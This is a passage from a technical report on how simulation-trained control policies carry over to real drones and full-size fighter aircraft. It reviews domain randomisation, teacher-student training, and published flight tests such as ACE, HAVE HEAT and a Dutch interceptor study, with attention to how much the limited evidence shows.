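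The size of an error can also depend on the situation. To test an older gap-flying method, Wu and colleagues simulated position errors that grew with the square of the distance, so an error at 4 metres was 16 times as large as at 1 metre. The method's planned paths led to more collisions when the drone started farther away. If training uses one average noise level at every distance, the policy will rely too much on distant measurements and too little on close ones.

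Developers can train with simple simulated noise that persists over time. Wu and colleagues gave the simulated camera slightly wrong optical settings for a whole episode. They altered the mask in blocks of 2 by 2 or 4 by 4 pixels, so that errors along its edges formed clumps. They also held each error in the drone's response for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The team reports that the changes to the camera and mask made real flights more repeatable, but gives no separate figures for their effect.

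### Teacher-student training

Reinforcement learning directly from camera images is slow because the policy must learn to interpret the images and to fly at the same time. Teacher-student training separates the two tasks. Wu and colleagues did this in four steps.

1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning. It received the true positions of 32 points along the edge of the gap relative to the drone, along with the drone's true velocity. This took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer.
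2. They built a student that received only the mask image, the roll and pitch angles, and its own previous command. The student's network had a memory, so it could infer speed from successive images.
3. The student flew the simulated drone. At each moment, the teacher supplied the command it would have given in the same state, and training reduced the difference between the two commands. Because the student was flying, it also learned how to recover from its own mistakes.
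4. They loaded only the student onto the real drone.

A student can imitate a teacher only when its own readings contain enough information to work out what the teacher would do. The previous section's drone faces a wall and has no working camera, so it cannot tell which side the opening is on. A teacher that knows the true state always turns towards the opening. If training minimises the squared difference between their commands, the student learns to average the left and right turns and flies straight into the wall. Ordinary reinforcement learning would at least have taught it to turn one way or the other.

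Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by rewarding the teacher for keeping the gap in view, which helps the student observe more of the information the teacher has. For gaps that required the drone to pitch instead of roll, the student succeeded in all 15 flights at 30 degrees, 12 of 15 at 45 degrees and 11 of 15 at 60 degrees. The team attributes most of the failures to the student's lack of a direct speed measurement, a problem that got worse when the gap left the camera's view.

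### What happened without the randomisation

Wu and colleagues also tested on a real drone which parts of their randomisation mattered. They used a hardware-in-the-loop set-up, in which real equipment runs with some simulated inputs. The drone flew in a room with no physical gap. A motion-capture system measured its position, and a computer used that position to draw the mask that a camera would have produced. The test therefore included the effects of real motors and air, but not real camera images.

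The team trained versions each lacking either the random pushes, the random response errors or the variation in delay, and flew them at virtual gaps tilted by 30, 60 and 80 degrees. Removing any one of these had little effect on the teacher, but removing either the pushes or the response errors significantly lowered the student's success rate at 60 and 80 degrees. In typical failures, the drone drifted sideways into the long edge of the gap or lost height while tilting and hit the short edge. Varying the delay made no significant difference when the other two were present. The team attributes this to the drone's short rotational delay of about 20 milliseconds, which leaves time to correct an error with the next commands.

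The contrast between teacher and student suggests that randomisation matters most when a policy has to infer its own motion. In a simulator without unexpected forces, a student can estimate its speed by adding up its past commands and largely ignore the camera. This fails on a real drone, where the same commands produce slightly different motion. When training includes random pushes, the student cannot detect them from its commands, so it has to use the images. The differences may be imprecise. When the team compared its policies with older methods in the same set-up, it ran nine trials per case, so a single flight changes a success rate by 11 percentage points.

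In tests with physical gaps and a real camera, the complete system succeeded in 29 of 30 flights through gaps rolled by up to 60 degrees and in 27 of 30 through steeper ones. In simulation, the student's success rates were 97.5% at 60 degrees and 92.3% at 80 degrees, so performance on this task was only slightly lower on real hardware.

### How much to randomise

If the ranges are too narrow, the real machine may fall outside them, in which case the formal guarantees in the previous section no longer apply. For example, a drone with 70% more drag than estimated would be outside the range that Han and colleagues used. Performance can decline gradually outside a range, however. Han and colleagues trained their policy with target points moving at up to 2 metres per second. In simulated tests, it succeeded in 96% of flights at 2.2 metres per second, 92% at 2.8 and 78% at 3.4.

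If the ranges used in training are too wide, the policy has to prepare for machines that do not exist. Suppose a real drone must always be able to stop within 1.6 metres, and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second squared, so it can safely fly at up to 4 metres per second. If training varies the braking force by ±20%, a policy that cannot tell how strong its brakes are must stay below about 3.6 metres per second. With a variation of ±50%, the limit falls to 2.8. With ±100%, some simulated drones cannot brake at all, so no speed is safe for them, and the policy may learn to stay where it is or fail to learn anything useful.

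Neither drone paper compares wider and narrower ranges, so their results do not show which width works best. One method that Aljalbout and colleagues describe starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy succeeds. This keeps training from being too hard at the start, but does not by itself show which conditions the real machine will meet. Other methods, such as the one by Fickinger and colleagues in the previous section, use recordings from the real machine instead.

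Randomisation can also improve performance. Wu and colleagues trained two students with the same teacher, one with randomisation and one without, and tested both on gaps that moved sideways, which neither had seen in training. The student trained with randomisation could pass through faster-moving gaps, and it kept the gap in view at speeds of 3 metres per second and above, while the other did not. The team attributes this to the random disturbances, which exposed the student to many kinds of relative motion between drone and gap during training.

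Limiting a drone's speed can make its policy more robust. Wu and colleagues trained policies with speed limits of 3, 4 and 5 metres per second and with no limit, which allowed peaks of about 6.5. In simulation, the teacher policy's success rate stayed high at every setting, but the student policy fell further behind as the speed rose. Performance on the real drone also fell at higher speeds. The camera supplied 60 images a second, so the drone moved 6.7 centimetres between images at 4 metres per second and 10.8 centimetres at 6.5. Flying faster also left less time to correct mistakes and made the simulator's inaccuracies more harmful. The team chose 4 metres per second as a compromise.

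Training one policy for more tasks can also reduce its performance. When Wu and colleagues combined their rolling and pitching teachers into one student, the success rate in simulation fell from 92.3% to 88.6% for gaps rolled by 80 degrees, and from 100% to 90.8% for gaps pitched by 20 degrees. They suspect that a slightly pitched gap can look ambiguous, so the student does not reliably imitate the right teacher.

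### Adapting during operation

A policy that can identify the machine it is controlling can adjust its caution to suit that machine. In the braking example, a drone could brake briefly, measure how quickly it slows, and then choose its speed.

Rapid motor adaptation, first used on legged robots, is a well-known method of this kind. In simulation, a network compresses the true physical parameters, such as mass and friction, into a short list of numbers that the policy learns to use. A second network learns to estimate the same numbers from recent sensor readings and commands. On the real robot, the second network replaces the first and updates its estimate as the robot moves. A policy with memory can learn to do something similar without a separate network, as the student policy trained by Wu and colleagues did when it inferred its own speed.

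The estimate can cover only the kinds of variation that the simulator included. It can also be wrong when a sensor fails, because the fault can look like a change in the machine. If a height sensor freezes, the recent readings look like those of an aircraft that no longer responds to its elevator. A network that never trained with frozen sensors has not learned to identify the sensor as the cause.

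### Further training on real data

Developers can continue training on the real machine or mix real recordings with simulated ones. Niu and colleagues, in work surveyed by Aljalbout and colleagues, combined a small amount of real data with simulated experience. They penalised the policy for relying on simulated situations where the simulator disagreed strongly with reality. Torne and colleagues used real data to build a simulation of a particular scene and trained their policy there. Much of the evidence for mixing real and simulated data comes from robot arms, which can usually fail at a task without being destroyed.

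Wu and colleagues found a case where real-world training might help. A policy completed a course of three closely spaced gaps in simulation but sometimes failed at the second or third gap on the real drone. The real and simulated drones were in nearly the same state after the first gap, so accumulated position error did not fully explain the failures. The team suspects that the policy's memory had diverged from its memory in simulation, and that the course left too little room to recover.

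One proposal is to continue training the policy on a real drone with virtual gaps, so that mistakes do not cause collisions with a frame. The policy would learn from real motors and air, but the images would still come from a simulator. The drone would also have to stay within range of the motion-capture system.

### What has lasted from the early work

Researchers developed several of these ideas for robots. Drone navigation was one of the earliest uses of domain randomisation. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained a policy against a second program that learned to apply the most disruptive forces it could. Golemo and colleagues used a neural network to correct a simulator in 2018. In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues widened the randomisation ranges automatically while training a robot hand.

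Randomisation was appealing partly because it seemed to remove the need for painstaking measurement. *Agile Autonomy* (2020), an early paper on fast drone flight, argued that simulated data with randomisation and simplified sensor inputs were enough to train policies for the real world. Current drone work still uses both, but developers now also measure delays and thrust carefully and vary many of the simulator's settings around the measured values.

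A policy that succeeds in simulation can still need substantial work before it runs on real hardware. In *Whole-Body Control Through Narrow Gaps From Pixels To Action*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a teacher policy and a student policy to fly a simulated drone through narrow gaps. They tested this method only with little or no noise and said that the results could not be transferred directly to a real drone.

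## What have simulation-trained agents done in full-size aircraft?

Since December 2022, agents trained in simulators have flown full-size fighter aircraft in the United States and Sweden. "Agent" is the usual word in these programmes for the control software, made up of one or more policies and the code connecting them to the aircraft. Most of the American flights used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that a computer can fly while a pilot on board stands ready to take over.

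Any flight in a real aircraft tests an agent with real aerodynamics and control delays, but it tests the agent with real sensor data about an opponent only if sensors observe that opponent. In several of these trials, a computer generated the opponent, or the opponent transmitted its own position.

| Trial | Aircraft | Opponent | Agent's information about the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | simulated | simulated | exact, from the simulator |
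| Air Combat Evolution, December 2022 | real | simulated | generated by computer |
| Air Combat Evolution, September 2023 | real | real F-16 | transmitted by the F-16 |
| Have Remy, 2025 | real | simulated missile | generated by computer |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | real | real Gripen D | onboard sensors, with support from a radar aircraft |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | real | real T-38 | infrared sensor on the aircraft |
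| VENOM, July 2026 | real | not disclosed | not disclosed |

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to test whether an agent could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams trained agents to fly a simulated F-16. At the final event in August 2020, an agent from a small company, Heron Systems, beat the other teams' agents and then an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights.

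The agents in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials received exact information about both aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, by Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), describes Lockheed Martin's runner-up agent. At each step, the simulator supplied the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and rate of rotation without sensor noise. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, by DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who worked at the laboratory that built the simulator, lists "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features.

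Exact information mattered because an agent scored hits without firing a gun, by keeping its opponent inside a cone that extended 3,000 feet from its aircraft's nose and spread 1 degree to each side. At 1,000 feet, that leaves about 17 feet on either side of the centre line. If the opponent crosses at 400 feet per second and its reported position is a tenth of a second old, the position is wrong by 40 feet, and an agent that aims straight at it misses. The AlphaDogfight agents never had to deal with such an error.

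According to DeMay and colleagues, the human pilot's virtual-reality headset displayed the opponent's distance, relative altitude and closing speed, and the organisers intended this to match what Heron's agent received. But the pilot had to read the display and react, while the agent could act on exact numbers about ten times a second.

Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* describes other differences from real flying. The simulation did not enforce the training rule that keeps aircraft 500 feet apart, and both sides broke it routinely. The pilot said the agent exploited his reluctance to fly so close. But he sat in a chair and did not have to endure the g-forces of a real dogfight.

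In earlier rounds, the winning team Heron's agents dropped below the minimum altitude, which counted as a loss, in almost half of defensive situations. Heron concentrated on this fault before the final. In the last dogfight, the human pilot tried to exploit it by taking the fight low, but the agent stayed above the limit.

### Air Combat Evolution

The contest was a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that put agents into the X-62A. DARPA had planned to try them on smaller aircraft first but skipped that stage. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), a joint team made 12 test flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California in December 2022. ACE's agents flew dogfights, and agents from a separate AFRL programme flew longer-range engagements. The agents flew the real aircraft against computer-generated opponents.

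In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results." He did not say what the differences were. Engineers could revise an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours.

In September 2023, a crewed F-16 took the place of the simulated opponent. In head-on passes, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other while closing at 1,200 miles per hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. The X-62A located the F-16 through a data link instead of its own sensors. Hefron told The War Zone, a defence news site, and other outlets that engineers had fitted pods to both aircraft. The F-16 transmitted its state over the link, and the X-62A passed the data to the agent.

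James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, described this data as "perfect state data", while Hefron said it still contained noise and was not as clean as in a simulator. They may not disagree much, because an aircraft's own navigation system usually measures its position much better than another aircraft's sensors could. Neither man said how large the errors were, so it isn't possible to judge how hard they were to handle.

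According to The War Zone, the agent needed the data link because the X-62A's sensors did not cover every direction. A radar in an aircraft's nose covers only a cone ahead, and a dogfighting opponent often flies outside it. The link let the agent know where the opponent was even then, but a real enemy would not transmit its position.

Valpiani defended the arrangement as a way to change one thing at a time. If an agent has good information about its opponent and still flies differently than it did in simulation, engineers can look for the cause in the aircraft, the air or the timing of commands. This is reasonable for an early test, but it means the flights mainly tested the dynamics part of the reality gap and provided very little evidence about the perception part.

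### What the ACE developers changed

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the ACE developers, reports that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one". Shield AI's agents practised in millions of simulated dogfights a day, and the company tested them with real aircraft hardware on the ground before they flew.

Pilots on the early flights found that an agent approached its target too aggressively when lining up a gun shot. They recommended limiting the closing speed according to distance. Shield AI does not publish the rule, but a limit of 100 feet per second for every 1,000 feet of distance, for example, would leave at least ten seconds before a collision at the current closing speed. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

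The simulator's physics may not have caused this problem. The agent may have flown as it had in training, where fast approaches scored well because the reward did not reflect what pilots considered safe. In that case, correcting the simulated drag or adding sensor noise would not have helped. Developers may need flight tests to find mistakes in the reward as well as errors in the simulator.

The team also fed flight data back into the simulator (Fortune, 2024). Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, told the magazine that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". According to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. This figure shows how much engineering the project needed, but it doesn't measure how far flight differed from simulation, because some of the changes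 may have added new functions.

The safety pilots never had to take over during the 21 flights, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. Officials have not said who won the dogfights, and Valpiani cited national security. Shield AI says that before a live flight, an agent had to win more than 90% of the dogfights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. The company gives no corresponding rates for the real flights, so readers cannot calculate how much performance differed in flight.

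### Have Remy

Have Remy, a 2025 project of the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin, trained agents to evade missiles. Participants told Aerospace America that Lockheed Martin built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulators under randomised conditions, a form of domain randomisation. The best agents moved to a medium-fidelity simulator and then to a high-fidelity one, where test pilot students sat in the cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in flight. Testing agents in several simulators helps to remove those that exploit an error in one simulator, but not those that exploit an error all the simulators share. At least five agents then flew the X-62A, in about six flights over Edwards that autumn.

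The crew took off by hand, picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet connected to the aircraft, and pressed a button. The agent then flew the X-62A to avoid a simulated missile. Each attempt ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back control and landed or set up another attempt. Lockheed Martin counts over 100 test points, or planned trials, according to the aviation news site The Aviationist, which works out to about 17 per flight.

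Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar to the crews, but one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, so that the crew floated out of their seats during a long outside turn. This may have been a useful tactic that human pilots avoid because it is unpleasant, or the simulator may have penalised such forces too little. It isn't possible to tell which from the participants' accounts.

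The participants stressed that they were testing whether their training method would carry over from simulation to flight, not whether the agents evaded every missile; in some scenarios, evasion was impossible. The three people interviewed agreed that the method had carried over. This conclusion would be easier to assess if the team had published a comparison of simulated and real flight paths, or a count of the attempts that ended at a safety limit.

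Evading a missile also depends on detecting it, and a combat aircraft's warning sensors may report it late, in the wrong place or not at all. Neither account explains how the agents learned the simulated missile's position, or whether the team added errors to that position. The flights are therefore evidence of how the agents handled the aircraft, but not of how they would cope with real missile warnings.

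### HAVE HEAT

In April 2026, the X-62A used its own sensor to follow a real aircraft. In a test programme called HAVE HEAT, agents carried out 27 intercepts of a T-38, a crewed jet trainer, over eight flights. The sensor was a Legion Pod, an infrared search-and-track device that detects an aircraft's heat without emitting a signal. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026).

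The agents probably received processed tracks rather than raw infrared images, although no official account says so explicitly. A track is a running estimate of a target's position and motion, which software computes from a series of detections. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) says that an agent used "targeting information" from the sensor, and that the X-62A tracked the T-38 and fed data to the agent. Ryan's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (2026) says that the pod tracked the target. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* refers to "live, noisy target-tracking data".

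The Air Force's own release, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, refers less specifically to "live infrared sensor data", which could mean tracks or images. Lockheed Martin describes the sensor feeds as classified, which may be why the descriptions are vague. The Air Force has been more explicit about its plans for radar. In a 2024 document quoted in The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026), it asks for a radar that provides raw data for machine learning to process on board the X-62A.

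What the test can show depends on whether the agents received images or tracks. An agent that receives images has to find a small warm spot against clouds or terrain. If it receives tracks, the pod's software has already found the target. Crewed Air Force fighters already carried the pod, according to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. If the agents received tracks, HAVE HEAT tested whether they could fly an intercept using real tracks with real errors, which is still harder than following a position that the target transmits.

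Kohler, who is also the test wing's chief spokesman, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that human operators locked onto the targets in the earlier dogfight tests, whereas the AI did so itself in HAVE HEAT (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*). His account of the dogfights does not match Hefron's, in which the F-16 transmitted its state, but in both accounts the earlier agents did not have to find their opponent. Locking on does not prove that the HAVE HEAT agents processed images, because software can select a target from a list of tracks.

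The published accounts also do not include how the X-62A obtained its distance to the T-38. A single infrared image shows a target's direction but gives no direct measurement of its distance. A target 5 miles away that crosses at 200 miles per hour moves through the view at the same rate as one 10 miles away that crosses at 400. An aircraft can distinguish the two by manoeuvring and tracking how the target's direction changes, or by using another sensor.

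Lockheed Martin reports 27 successful intercepts, but neither it nor the Air Force has disclosed how many attempts failed, so the agents may have succeeded in 27 out of 27 attempts or 27 out of 40. Lockheed Martin also does not define success beyond reaching "a tactical intercept position", or say whether the T-38 tried to escape. Even 27 successes in 27 attempts would be consistent with a substantial failure rate, which a later section calculates.

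### The Gripen E and VENOM flights

Swedish tests had used onboard sensors against a real aircraft a year earlier. The manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew Helsing's Centaur agent on a Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025. Centaur handled combat beyond visual range, where aircraft find each other with sensors from many miles away. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three flights, the last against a crewed Gripen D. The Gripen E's sensors supplied targeting data, and Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated weapons.

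A radar aircraft supplemented both fighters' own sensors with targeting data and command information. In some runs, the team switched off the command-and-control data to test how well Centaur coped without it. This is closer to a missing-input test than anything in the published accounts of the American flights. But neither The War Zone nor Saab's press release, which Joint Forces reproduced, reports how the agent's performance changed or whether the team also cut off the radar aircraft's targeting data.

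The developers varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft, so the test depended less on a single favourable set-up. They did not publish how often Centaur won. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* notes that a safety pilot was on board. Helsing estimated that by the third flight the agent had accumulated the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours of simulation. This estimate does not measure how realistic the practice was.

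Saab later flew agents it had developed itself. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that they trained for millions of simulated hours and controlled a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios. The article says flight had "validated" this ability, but does not identify the sensors or the opponent, or give any results.

VENOM is a US programme that converts ordinary F-16s so that agents can fly them. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that an agent first controlled one of these aircraft in July 2026, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A test pilot stayed in the cockpit and could take back control with a switch. Engineers had automated the aircraft's flight controls and sensors without altering its core software.

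Hefron had said earlier that the VENOM aircraft would be able to sense their surroundings in ways the X-62A could not. The July announcement does not say whether the agent used that ability, what manoeuvres it flew or how well it performed. The flight therefore adds little evidence about sensing, but it shows that an agent can control a converted F-16 from the regular fleet and not only the X-62A, which is a unique test aircraft.

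### How strong is the evidence?

Most public information about these agents comes from the companies that built them or the agencies that paid for them. Many news outlets covered HAVE HEAT, but they relied largely on two press releases, one from Lockheed Martin and one from the Air Force, so their articles don't amount to independent confirmation. The companies and agencies had little reason to invent a flight, but they had reason to leave out any attempts that went badly.

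Secrecy explains some of the gaps, but not necessarily all of them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of software that keeps the X-62A within safety limits. The software passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot tried to push the aircraft past the limits. A human flew the aircraft, and 14 is a small number, but the paper gives both the number of trials and the number of successes. The accounts of HAVE HEAT and Have Remy do not give both.

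Safety pilots can stop a mistake before it becomes an accident, so the absence of a crash is weak evidence that an agent is safe. The number of times they intervene is more informative, and the ACE record of no takeovers in 21 flights is the most useful figure that any of these programmes has published. The record is still incomplete, because AFRL mentions that the X-62A also has a "safety trip system" but does not report how often it activated.

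The testers also chose the scenarios. They knew the type of opponent and the airspace in advance, and in ACE they worked up from easier manoeuvres to harder ones. This is normal in flight testing. Hefron compared the problem to a self-driving car that performs well on a closed track and then fails in downtown San Francisco.

The evidence is strongest for control of the aircraft. Agents trained by several separate teams have flown real F-16s and Gripens through demanding manoeuvres, in some cases near another crewed aircraft. Developers had to revise the agents after flying them, but the agents still got most of their practice in simulation. These results are good evidence that simulation training has at least some use for full-size aircraft, despite differences in dynamics.

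There is much less evidence about sensing. Among these trials, only HAVE HEAT and the Centaur flights have public accounts that describe agents using onboard sensor data about a real opponent, and neither has a published error rate. Apart from the Gripen runs without command data, no account describes an agent that had to continue after losing an input, and none describes an agent that received a false track.

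## What do drone experiments show about control and perception separately?

A simulation-trained policy may fail in flight because of wrong dynamics, wrong sensor data or both. The fighter programmes in the previous section published few failures, and their flights were too expensive and risky to repeat dozens of times. Small drones are cheap enough to crash, so researchers can test more freely and often publish what went wrong.

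Researchers can also replace one real component at a time. If a real drone chases a virtual target, the flight tests the aircraft's control but not the software that finds targets in camera images. Wu and colleagues used this method when they flew a real drone through simulated gaps. If a simulated drone gets an ideal camera instead of a noisy one, any improvement must come from the camera.

### Three tests of one interceptor

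Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained a control policy in simulation and used it to fly a fixed-wing interceptor in the Netherlands. The interceptor's task is to come within 3 metres of another aircraft. A detector program draws a box around the target in each image from a camera in the nose. A Kalman filter, which combines a series of measurements with a simple model of motion, estimates the target's position and speed from these boxes. The policy receives this estimate and data about the interceptor's own motion, and sets the throttle and control surfaces directly.

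The team first tested the whole system at once and could not tell whether the policy or the detector had caused the failures, so it worked up to a real target through two easier tests.

In the easiest test, a program calculated where a stationary virtual object 1.7 metres wide would appear in the camera image and sent the resulting box to the filter. The aircraft and the wind were real, but the test bypassed the detector, so the interceptor never lost sight of its target. Video showed it passing through the virtual object on five of six attempts. On two of those five, the pilot switched the policy off just before the pass, and the aircraft continued through the target without further commands from him. On the failed attempt, it turned away about 70 metres from the target. The team suspects a bad estimate from the filter but did not record the filter's output on that flight.

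The team then flew the virtual target around an oval course at 8 metres per second. The interceptor came within 3 metres on four of eight attempts, including one within 0.3 metres. It missed by 5.6 and 7.3 metres on two others. The team aborted the remaining two when the interceptor steered away from the target.

Finally, the interceptor chased a real aircraft of the same type, whose pilot tried to evade it. An operator aimed the interceptor by hand and switched on the policy once the detector appeared to have found the target. The team counts three of the six attempts as successes because, in those three, both pilots had to take over to avoid a collision.

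| Target | Source of the target's position | Success criterion | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| virtual, stationary | calculated | passes through target on video | 5 of 6 | 44% to 97% |
| virtual, moving | calculated | within 3 metres | 4 of 8 | 22% to 78% |
| real aircraft | camera and detector | pilots take over to avoid a collision | 3 of 6 | 19% to 81% |

### How little six flights settle

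A Wilson interval is a range of success rates that are reasonably consistent with a small number of trials. For $n$ independent trials with an observed success rate $\hat p$, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three successes in six give 19% to 81%. An interceptor that succeeds 80% of the time would score exactly three out of six in about 8% of such tests, and so would one that succeeds only 20% of the time. If half of all attempts succeeded, the team would need more than 90 flights to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points on either side.

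More flights would not make the three success rates directly comparable, because the targets and the criteria for success differed. The rate fell from five in six against a stationary target to four in eight against a moving virtual one, which is harder to hit, before the team had used the detector. The rate against the real aircraft was also one half, but the team used a looser criterion for that test, so real perception may still have reduced performance. From the size of the target in the video, the team estimates that the interceptor came within 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres on its three successful attempts, all outside the 3-metre limit used for the moving virtual target. The true distances were probably smaller on at least two attempts, when the interceptor flew underneath the target, and the pilots broke off on purpose. The target's flight log became corrupted 17 seconds after launch, so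 nobody can check the true distances.

The success rate also depends on the direction of approach. In simulation, the policy intercepted 83% of targets when it started behind them and 47% when it started at 45 degrees to their path. A different mix of approaches could therefore change the success rate by more than any two of the flight tests differed.

The virtual tests were also easier to pass because the team used the aircraft's own estimate of its position both to place the target and to measure the miss. An error in that estimate would not show up in the result, so the 0.3-metre pass is not evidence of 0.3-metre accuracy against a real object.

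The virtual tests show that the policy could control a real aircraft when it had good information about the target. They are more persuasive because the policy flew well enough despite a serious mistake in the training simulator. After the flights, the team discovered that the simulator's equations had mixed two frames of reference, which made turning about twice as hard in training as in reality. This error probably did less harm than the opposite one would have, since the real aircraft was easier to turn than the one the policy had practised on.

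The team trained more than 120 policies but discusses only the one that intercepted targets in real flight. The study is therefore evidence that this kind of training can work, but not of how often it does.

### Faults between the policy and the sensors

Some of the problems came from how the team had connected the components. One was the slow flight data described in the first section. An aircraft flying at 25 metres per second travels 2.5 metres between updates at 10 updates a second, the lowest rate in the early flights, but only half a metre at 50 updates a second, the highest rate used in training.

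An earlier version of the policy also received the time since the start of the engagement. In simulation, this number could not exceed the length of an episode. On the real aircraft, the program ran continuously while an operator switched its control on and off, so the number soon grew larger than any value in training. The policy behaved unpredictably, and the team removed the input.

The two aborted flights against the moving virtual target probably had a similar cause. The team believes the filter produced an unreasonable position and distance, far outside the training range. The detector was not in use, so a better one would not have helped.

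Distance is especially hard to estimate with one camera. The filter assumes that the target's wings are 1.7 metres across and calculates the distance from their apparent width in pixels. If the width measurement has a typical error of $\sigma_w$ pixels, the distance $Z$ has a typical error of

$$\sigma_Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fW}\,\sigma_w$$

where $W$ is the wingspan and $f$ is the focal length of the camera, about 1,108 pixels. With the noise that the team assumed, the error is about 4 metres at a distance of 50 metres, 21 metres at 100 and 60 metres at 150. In simulated tests that started 150 to 200 metres from the target, farther than in training, the filter's estimates became unstable and the policy sometimes lost control of the aircraft.

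### Dropouts and a false target

The team first simulated missed detections by dropping individual images at random, but the filter easily filled these short gaps. The team then grouped the missed images into longer dropouts and increased their average length from 0.2 to 0.7 seconds during training.

After correcting the simulator, the team tested the policy with average dropouts of up to 2.8 seconds, running 144 episodes at each length. The success rate fell as the average dropout lengthened to about 1.4 seconds but, to the team's surprise, fell no further with longer dropouts. The way the simulator generates dropouts may explain this. At any given distance, the simulated detector works for a fixed share of the time, so longer dropouts are also rarer. At 50 metres, that share is 73%, so dropouts averaging 1.4 seconds follow an average of 3.8 seconds of detections, and dropouts averaging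 2.8 seconds follow an average of 7.6 seconds. The one simulated interception that the team describes in detail took about 6 seconds, so an attempt could easily end before a long dropout began.

In one of the successful flights against the real aircraft, the detector lost the target for at least 1.7 seconds and then found it again. In another flight, the operators mistook a bird or a different aircraft for the target. The detection of that object faded as they switched on the policy. Six seconds into the engagement, the detector had found nothing for 3.7 seconds, but the interceptor was still steadily following the filter's prediction.

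The team regards this persistence as a benefit of training with dropouts. It helps when the target is real and about to reappear, but it also makes the interceptor chase something that isn't there. The simulator included missed detections but no false ones, so the policy was not trained to give up on a wrong target. The detector gives each box a confidence score, but the filter accepts every box that scores above 0.3 and then discards the score.

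The team isolated perception most cleanly in simulation, where it could replace only the camera. The ideal camera had a 180-degree view and detected every target within it, while the ordinary one had a 60-degree view, noise and dropouts. The team ran 896 episodes with each camera at each level of difficulty. As the task became harder, the policy's success rate fell much more slowly with the ideal camera. At the hardest levels, two conventional guidance methods with the ideal camera did about as well as the policy with the ordinary one, so better perception helped about as much as better control. These tests measure the effect of the faults the team chose to simulate. The team had no measurements of how often the real detector failed.

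The team also replaced a component to investigate why the policy kept swinging the rudder from side to side. The ideal camera made the filter's position estimates almost perfect, but the swinging continued, so its purpose was not to improve those estimates. When the team fed the policy false distances, the swinging grew or shrank with the reported distance, not the real one. The team never found the reason for the swinging.

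### A test with very little to perceive

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, compared controllers on a much simpler task, in which a 27-gram drone had to climb to half a metre, then to one metre, and come back down to half a metre. They trained four controllers with different reinforcement-learning algorithms and calculated a fifth, conventional one from a mathematical model. The model contained only the drone's height and vertical speed. They then ran all five on the real drone and measured the time-weighted error,

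$$\int_0^T t\,|e(t)|\,dt$$

where $e(t)$ is the height error at time $t$. Multiplying by $t$ makes an error count for more if it occurs late in the flight.

| Controller | Error in simulation | Error in flight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG (learned) | 39.3 | 63.1 | +61% |
| TD3 (learned) | 33.9 | 50.1 | +48% |
| LQI (conventional) | 37.1 | 53.4 | +44% |
| TD-MPC2 (learned) | 47.6 | 58.7 | +23% |
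| PPO (learned) | 60.3 | 55.2 | −8% |

Agyei and colleagues state that this error rose by 35 to 60% for all the algorithms, but their results, shown here, roughly support that for only three of the five controllers. The controller trained with PPO improved slightly in flight, though it had been the worst of the five in simulation.

The conventional controller's error also rose by 44%, so learning cannot be the only reason performance fell. The simple model left out much of the real drone's behaviour, and every controller used between three and six times as much control effort in flight as in simulation. The size of the gap between simulation and flight also depends on the measure. All four learned controllers overshot the target height by less in flight than in simulation, while the conventional one overshot by more.

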